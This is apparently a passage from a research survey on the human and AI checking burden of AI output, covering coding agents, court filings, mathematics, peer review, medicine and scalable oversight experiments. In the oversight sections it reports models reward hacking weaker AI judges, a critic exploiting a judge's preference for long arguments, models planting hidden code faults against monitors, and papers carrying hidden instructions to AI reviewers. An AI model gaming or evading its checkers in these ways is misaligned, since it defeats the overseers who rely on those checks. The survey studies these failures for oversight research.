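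The researchers used a program to scan the code for known kinds of vulnerability before and after each change, and the results give some support to the second explanation. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent shared the work and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. Yet users objected to the agent's work about as often when vibe coding as in other sessions. They may have objected mainly to problems they could see, such as a button that didn't work, while a flaw that lets an attacker read private files causes no visible trouble. People are also bad at finding rare errors by reading, and these flaws occurred only about once in 2,100 lines.

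The comparison is imperfect because developers may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, and some of the scanner's warnings may be false alarms. But a scanner costs almost nothing to run, so these developers could have been warned about each of these flaws without reading any code.

### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Claude Code long asked its user for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, used the figure to justify letting the agent act with fewer requests on most of the company's plans. It acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but suggests that manual review can become habitual.

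Users also change their behaviour with experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. For people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users thus seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance.

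These figures may reflect trust that the agent has earned. A user who has watched an agent run the same harmless command 200 times learns nothing from approving it again, and she can spend that time watching for real trouble. The figures may instead reflect users who have stopped reading the requests and would approve a harmful one too. Anthropic mentions a third possibility, that some users always wanted the agent to act independently and took a while to change the settings.

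Two users can have the same approval rate but catch very different shares of the harmful requests. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful, and approves 970. The first reads every request and refuses the 30 harmful ones. The second refuses 30 at random and catches about one harmful request. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second about 3%.

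Part of the rise in interruptions may come from users no longer approving individual actions, rather than from greater vigilance. Interrupting is then their only way to stop an agent in the middle of its work, so they will do it more often even if they pay no more attention than before. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who gave up after ten, so finding out whether experience changes how people check would require following the same users over time.

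Better data would start with an independent judgment of which requests a user should have refused. A company could have a security specialist review a random sample of approved requests, or plant a few requests that a careful user would refuse. It could also compare how quickly users approve different kinds of request. A user with well-founded trust should approve a harmless search at once but pause before letting the agent delete a folder, while a user who has stopped reading will approve both equally fast. A user with well-founded trust should also become more cautious for a while after the agent makes a serious mistake or the company switches to an unfamiliar model. If a user's approvals don't change in either case, their trust has little to do with how well the agent performs.

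Coding tools already record most of this, including the time between a request and the answer. Checking habits matter because people now use these tools for much of the working week. Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours a week.

### What people report in surveys

The best-known survey figure on unchecked output comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. KPMG advises companies on AI, so it benefits if they worry about how their staff use it, but university researchers led the study and the sample is unusually large.

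The 66% counts people who have left AI output unchecked at least once, so it doesn't measure how much output goes unchecked. It includes people who skip one check in a hundred as well as people who never check anything. Skipping a check can also be sensible, for example when the output is a list of ideas for a team lunch. The software company's records are more informative about how much goes unchecked, because they count pieces of work. In those records, 32% of changes had no human review, but the figure comes from one company, and an AI reviewer had looked at many of those changes.

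Workday estimates that nearly 40% of the time people save with AI goes to rework, such as correcting and rewriting what it produced. An employee who saves five hours a week would spend about two of them on rework. Workday sells business software with AI features and offers to solve this problem, and its figure relies on employees' own estimates of the time they saved and the time they spent on rework.

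The second weakness is more serious. Suppose the employee is right about the two hours of rework, but AI saved her only three hours rather than the five she estimated. Rework then takes up two thirds of the saving instead of 40%. If AI saved her less than two hours, she would have been better off without it. Such mistakes are realistic, since the developers in METR's first trial mistook a slowdown for a speed-up.

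The person who saves time isn't always the one who does the rework. Scientific American reports that Berkeley researchers found engineers can end up helping co-workers who have produced incomplete software with AI. It also mentions open-source projects whose core developers lose time to low-quality AI-written submissions. A survey will miss this work if it asks employees only about the time they save and their own rework, and not about the time they spend on other people's AI output.

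Google's 2025 DORA survey questioned nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to Bhati, it found that organisations that used more AI delivered more software but less stably, meaning roughly that more of their releases caused trouble. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the finding on stability. That finding seems to conflict with the flat revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied. But DORA compared different organisations at one time, and those that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways. The study by He and colleagues followed a single organisation, which may have had unusually good automatic tests. Neither study can rule out that the other is right about most companies.

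### Where records and memories differ

Surveys and records both show that people often use AI output without checking it, and that correcting it takes a lot of work. They differ mostly on how much time AI saves. MIT Sloan quotes an economist who hears from developers that they can do in minutes what used to take an entire day, but in the GitHub data, developers' releases rose by only 30%. Both can be true if developers are describing only the writing of code and forgetting the days of testing, review and release decisions that follow.

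Almost none of these records measure minutes of checking. A log shows when a reviewer approved a change, but not when she began to read it. The closest to a direct measurement is still METR's first trial, in which people watched screen recordings and labelled what each developer was doing. The labels separated waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions and cleaning up code the developer had already accepted. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions that such labelling can be hard. It is also too laborious for a company with hundreds of developers, though even a small sample of recordings would be valuable.

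### Whether the burden has changed as models improved

The company's records run from before most developers there used AI to after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which makes them the closest thing to a time series on this question. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled over that period. Better models may have contributed by making developers willing to delegate more, but He and colleagues could not separate this effect from the general spread of AI use. When they added a fictitious August 2025 model release to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

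They found instead that a developer's output rose with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated, which may reflect practice with the tools. Demirer and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the models improved. Looking only at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, they found that its effect on commits levelled off for months, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Growth from practice should slow once most developers have learned to use the tools, but if better models are driving it, every major release could give reviewers more code to check.

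In the open-source sessions, users interrupted agents at about the same rate per turn over eight months. Models improved during that time, and users gave them more of the coding to do, so the two changes may have cancelled out. At a constant rate, a developer who runs more sessions still interrupts more often in total.

None of these series shows that the average piece of AI output needs less checking than it used to. At the company, the average change received less human attention in 2026 than in early 2025, but this was at least partly because reviewers were overloaded. The company could test whether the unreviewed changes were safe to skip by giving a random sample of them to experienced reviewers each quarter and counting the faults. By the rule of three, about 300 reviews without a serious fault would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of the skipped changes contain one that a careful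 reviewer would recognise. The company merges thousands of changes a month, so this would add little to the reviewing it already does.

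## Cases from courts, mathematics, peer review and medicine

Software logs show which changes nobody reviewed, but seldom which of them were wrong. Court records are better for identifying errors, because anyone can check whether a cited decision exists. When judges discover a citation to a nonexistent decision, they often describe how it got into the filing. Mathematics, academic peer review and medicine also have established ways of checking work, and outsiders can see some of what happens when those checks fail or fall behind.

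### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a chatbot can produce a correctly formatted citation to a decision that no court made. In the best-known example, which Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

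Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about fake legal content generated by AI. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases has been falling, though, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had counted only 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200, but some of that drop is probably due to decisions he hasn't found yet.

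Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms for the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers' use also grew, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations has fallen faster than the number of cases. The optimistic view of the verification burden looks right so far for this kind of error.

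People still file invented citations, even though looking one up takes a minute or two and the Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools for it. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and may not know that they need to check. Lawyers should know, but The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

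That lawyer had proof that the model had made things up in the same document, yet he still treated its corrections as a check. Charlotin's data also point to time pressure. People can now get AI answers without opening a chatbot. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer came up during an internet search.

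The judge in Louisiana fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. On its own, that fine gives lawyers a weak incentive to check their citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs two minutes to look up each one. The check costs $200 of her time, so if the fine were her only worry, she would check only if an unchecked brief had more than a 20% chance of leading to a fine. Damage to her reputation should worry her more. But she doesn't bear all the harm, because the other side and the court also lose time on cases that don't exist. Catalini and colleagues describe the same incentive for firms that skip checks.

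There is little sign that sanctions have changed much. Courts had been imposing them for about two years when the number of cases began its steepest climb, and Charlotin mainly credits technology for the later decline. Sanctions may still have slowed the growth, but nobody can observe how many lawyers checked their citations because of them. Some courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one that now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Comparing courts that adopted such rules at different times would give better evidence of the rules' effect than the overall trend does.

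Looking up a citation also catches only the crudest mistake. Someone has to open the decision to find a misrepresented quotation, and has to understand the case to find an argument that subtly hurts the client. An article in *Texas Lawyer* that Robert links to raises the possibility that subtler errors are replacing fake citations. If so, the number of errors could keep falling while the average error takes longer to find.

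Consultants have had similar trouble. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia apologised for a report that contained multiple AI-generated errors and was to cost the federal government A$440,000, according to The Conversation's *AI at Work Isn’t Always Helpful* (2025). Even a large, well-paid firm evidently can't be relied on to check its work. The same article cites a survey in which 40% of US workers had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues in the past month, and spent almost two hours on average dealing with each instance. As in court, much of the checking fell to the people who received the work.

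### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist can easily spend more than three hours reading one difficult proof.

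Many of the results came with machine-checked proofs in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of families, or about 156 of 372, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. The figures may differ partly because in some families Lean covers only a companion result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looked at 38 families and classed 19 as having a formal proof of the main result and five as having one only for companion results. In at least two of the 19, the formal proof turned out to be partial.

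Even when a Lean proof is complete, people still have to check that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. If the statement leaves out a condition, the model may have proved something much easier than the famous problem. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

Such mismatches are common even when people write the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems, translated by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors have made 511 corrections of this kind.

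Checking a theorem's statement takes far less work than checking its proof. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists took about two weeks to satisfy themselves that the formal proof, about a million lines of code, addresses the right problem. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

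The written version can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A reader who saw only that the check had succeeded would have trusted the faulty written proof.

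Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the claim checked in Lean is weaker than the one in print. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians usually build on the steps of a proof as well as its conclusion, and no machine had checked the steps in print.

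#### What reviewers have found since

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the October release. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts found the error behind the withdrawals. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have caught the error before the release by waiting a day.

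Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but the share with problems may be higher, since most had received little outside scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Late in November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

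Closer reading can turn up many more mistakes. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used an AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints, which may not all belong to the October release. The checker found a nontrivial mistake in every paper, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own review had missed them, and lists work on the Kakeya conjecture and the Langlands program among the papers' subjects. The main conclusions of all 11 papers survived revision, so the error rate was 100% counting any nontrivial mistake, but zero counting only false main conclusions. Since all 11 papers were on central problems, neither rate can be extended to the whole release.

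Machines can now formalise proofs much faster than before. Quanta reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Companies have also started to release formal proofs with their biggest results. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof of a well-known conjecture in complexity theory on 23 November, that both included a formal proof in Lean, and that Anthropic's passed three independent checking programs.

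The main shortage is now of people who can read the work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Infobae also quotes a professor whose colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A proof checker doesn't help with this, or with deciding who deserves the credit. According to Scientific American, experts who read an earlier set of OpenAI proofs found that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them.

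### Reviewers and area chairs at conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviewers write a report on each submission, and an area chair weighs the reports and helps decide whether to accept it. Submissions to ICLR rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, according to conference records that Gan and Gan compiled.

ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers that year, the first in which it required authors to review in return. Submissions per listed reviewer therefore fell by at least a fifth. The rule didn't cover area chairs, whose number grew by only 31.9%, so each had 14.1 submissions to handle instead of 11.6. An area chair with the same total time had about 18% less for each paper. NeurIPS showed the same pattern.

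A requirement like this is an unusually good way to add checking capacity, because each paper that needs a review can bring in someone who is required to review. The office with its fixed limit of 1,000 checks had nothing comparable. But the new reviewers may not be as capable or careful as the existing ones. Some authors apparently expect reviewers to leave the reading to AI. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes published papers that contain instructions to AI reviewers. And if less experienced reviewers disagree more often, the area chairs will have more disagreements to resolve on each paper, as well as more papers.

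AI tools may have contributed to the growth in submissions by making papers faster to write, but the growth of the field may have contributed too. Conferences can't separate the two effects by counting submissions, but they could use author names to check whether the number of papers per author rose, as it should have if AI made existing researchers more productive, or whether the number of authors rose instead because the field attracted more people.

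### Colonoscopy without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several medical centres introduced such a system. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

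That is a relative fall of about a fifth, and Gan and Gan consider it the closest real-world observation to the loss of unaided skill in their model. But the researchers in this observational study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with AI, so something other than skill could also have changed.

A change in the patients is one possible explanation. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds an adenoma, so unlike the detection rate used so far, it depends on how many patients have one. Suppose that before AI arrived, 40% of patients had an adenoma and doctors found it in 71% of those patients, which gives the 28.4%. A change in either percentage, or in both, could explain the later figure.

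| | Patients with an adenoma | Share of those the doctor recognises | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 71% | 28.4% |
| After, if doctors lost skill | 40% | 56% | 22.4% |
| After, if patients differed | 31.5% | 71% | 22.4% |

The result in the last row could arise if doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients and not for others. Telling the two explanations apart would require similar patients in both periods, or a second examination to find what the first one missed.

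Another possibility is that doctors used to having an AI point things out can still recognise an adenoma but look less closely when the AI is off. A hospital could fix this with a reminder, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Studies of pilots make loss of skill plausible. In one that Gan and Gan cite, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual approach, and recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience did. But flying and finding adenomas are different skills, so this doesn't establish how much of the six-point drop comes from lack of practice.

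The 22.4% covers only procedures without AI, so the drop also doesn't mean that the AI harmed patients overall. A hospital that nearly always uses the system might find more adenomas in total than before.

### How quickly each field could add checking capacity

The next table compares the kind of checking that each field can expand quickly with the kind that takes longer.

| Field | Can expand quickly | Expands slowly |
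|---|---|---|
| Courts | Software that looks up whether a citation exists | Lawyers and judges who read the cited decisions |
| Mathematics | Machine checking of formal proofs | Specialists who confirm what a statement means and explain the proof |
| Peer review | Reviewers, whose number ICLR more than doubled in a year | Area chairs, up by about a third |
| Medicine | AI that marks suspicious spots | Doctors who detect well without AI |

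Courts could act soonest, because the software exists and they already receive every filing. Machine checking in mathematics is improving within months, but training a specialist takes years, and a field may have only a few dozen people who can judge a particular result. Faster formal proofs could give these specialists more to read, since a result known to be correct is more worth understanding. In peer review, ICLR could extend its requirement to include serving as an area chair, but only for authors with enough experience to do the job.

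Medicine is the only one of the four fields where expanding the fast kind of checking may reduce the slow kind. A hospital could counter this by having doctors do some procedures without AI. It could start immediately, but the 2025 study doesn't show how long doctors would need to regain the skills they had lost.

These cases are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. Researchers can trace the Louisiana quotations or the sign error step by step because somebody eventually caught them, but errors that nobody caught leave no such record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why even Charlotin's count is too low. People miss many invented citations, judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and most state trial court decisions never appear in the databases he can search. The count also depends on the definition.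 Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is mostly limited to cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, whereas *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), includes suspected cases.

An equally serious problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so 462 cases in a quarter could be one in a hundred of those filings or one in a hundred thousand. If judges get used to fake citations and stop remarking on them, the count will fall even if the filings are no better.

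Checking a random sample would make it possible to estimate how common such cases are. OpenAI's release has about 216 families without a complete Lean proof. If specialists checked 60 of these at random and found no serious error, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 216 contain a serious error they would have recognised. Courts could do the same at much lower cost by running look-up software on a random selection of filings, whether or not anyone suspected the writers of using AI.

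## Tests of AI systems as checkers

Training a specialist who can judge a difficult proof takes years, while starting another copy of a language model takes seconds. If models can check other models' work, checking capacity can grow with computing power instead of with the number of qualified people. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. These AI helpers have to catch errors the person would miss, without raising so many false alarms that sorting them out takes as long as the original check.

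### A critic for the human reviewer

The simplest method gives the reviewer a second model, called a critic. The critic reads a question and an answer, then writes comments that each quote a passage and describe what is wrong with it. The reviewer decides which comments are right before judging the answer.

In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that earn high ratings. Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew what the critic should have found. When rating critiques of ordinary answers, a rater may miss the same fault as the critic and give it high marks anyway.

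CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code without it, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques listed more real problems and more false ones. Programmers who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms. If the critic missed a bug, they probably had a good chance of missing it too.

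GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current critic should find more, but the work being checked has also changed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A better critic reduces the reviewer's work only if its improvement outweighs the added difficulty of criticising the answers.

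### Two models debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge picks one. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to settle the one point the debaters disagree on.

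Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to a judge for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on debate up to 2024, which had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge directly. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages, rather than from the judge getting better at spotting bad arguments.

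Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The next table gives the share of correct choices. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

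| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but they finished at 58%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, and for a group that small, a final accuracy anywhere from 47% to 68% is plausible. Debate seems to correct some false beliefs, but it did not make these judges dependable checkers.

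Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate judgments from people. The first was to have several people read the same debate and vote, with more weight for those who were more confident. The group was right 65% of the time, and discussing the debate before voting did not improve this. The second was to keep only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which raised accuracy after a debate from 61% to 75% in the pooled human data. Only 28% of the judgments met that threshold, so an organisation using this rule would need another way to check the remaining 72%.

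The results for AI judges matter more for automating the whole process, and they are inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. In their version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments.

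Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro as critic with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 as critic with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, those judges also checked solutions much less often and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

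Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at this task and the judge treats its comments as claims to verify. That is plausible, but five combinations are too few to establish it, and the three that worked also contained the most capable models. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so trying this method takes little more than generating a second answer.

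Two models may help a weak AI judge more by working through their disagreement together than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a protocol of this kind led to more accurate verdicts than debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weak AI judges.

### When a model trains against its checker

Developers also use AI checkers to train models. Checking is harder in this setting because, as with training on human ratings, the model can learn to win approval without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

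In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw no answer key, but the researchers had one and could track the model's accuracy. When the judge worked alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy also held up for much longer.

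| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that compares answers with the key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Peak accuracy differs only slightly, but the slower decline after the peak is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

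The critic then learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They think this kind of failure will probably happen by default unless developers restrict the players.

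The experiment gives users a reason not to rely on a checker that the developer also used to train the model, because the model may have learned which mistakes that checker misses.

### What happens as the gap widens

So far, each experiment has compared a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had many models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

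*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*opponent − *E*overseer)/400))

where the two *E* terms are the ratings in that game. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 100 points behind, it wins 36% of the time. At 200 points this falls to 24%, at 400 to 9% and at 800 to 1%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with a general one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 100-point gain in the general rating can mean a gain of more or less than 100 points in a particular game, and the gain may differ between the two sides. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hidden faults in code, general ability helped the side planting the faults much more than the side looking for them. When stronger models planted the faults, they won mostly because more of the faults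 worked, not because the faults were harder to spot.

When the gap is too wide for one step, a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. The next table gives the success rates when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer.

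| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played contest between an AI and its monitor | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

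The implications depend on whether the overseer improves too. If an organisation replaces its AI checker whenever it adopts a better model, the gap needn't grow, and oversight could even become more reliable in tasks where ability helps the overseer more than the system it checks. If the overseer is a person, or an old model that nobody updates, the gap grows with each release. Suppose the two sides start with equal ratings and the overseer falls behind by 100 points a year. Its chance of success drops from 50% to 24% after two years and 9% after four.

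These percentages come from games in which the researchers instructed the models to act as opponents. They are not detection rates for ordinary work, where usually no one is trying to hide an error such as a false revenue figure in a briefing. The games are also simple, and Engels and colleagues consider tests in more realistic settings the most important next step. Their result is stronger evidence that the success of oversight depends on the task than it is for any particular success rate.

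### Errors that checkers share

If one AI checker misses too many errors, a user can add a second. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if the second is certain to miss half of the errors that the first misses, the pair misses at least 5% of all errors. A third checker with the same miss rate would reduce the 1% to 0.1% if its misses were also independent, but if it also missed the errors that the first two share, all three would still miss at least 5%.

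| | Each misses 10% | Each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% | 0.04% |
| Half of the misses always shared | at least 5% | at least 1% |

Better checkers still help in the second row. Cutting each checker's misses to a fifth also cuts the shared misses to a fifth, as long as half of each checker's misses are still shared. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found signs that that proportion may grow.

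They needed a measure that allows for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and it counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models favour the same wrong option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old and all the questions were multiple choice, so the trend may not hold for current models writing free text.

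Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. This is a problem for anyone who has a model check its own work or a closely related model's. Choosing a checker from another company is sensible but doesn't solve the problem. In one dataset that Kim and colleagues used, two closely related Meta models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, but across all models, having the same developer was associated with an increase in this rate of only two to seven percentage points.

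Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that such a panel contains is approximately

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6.

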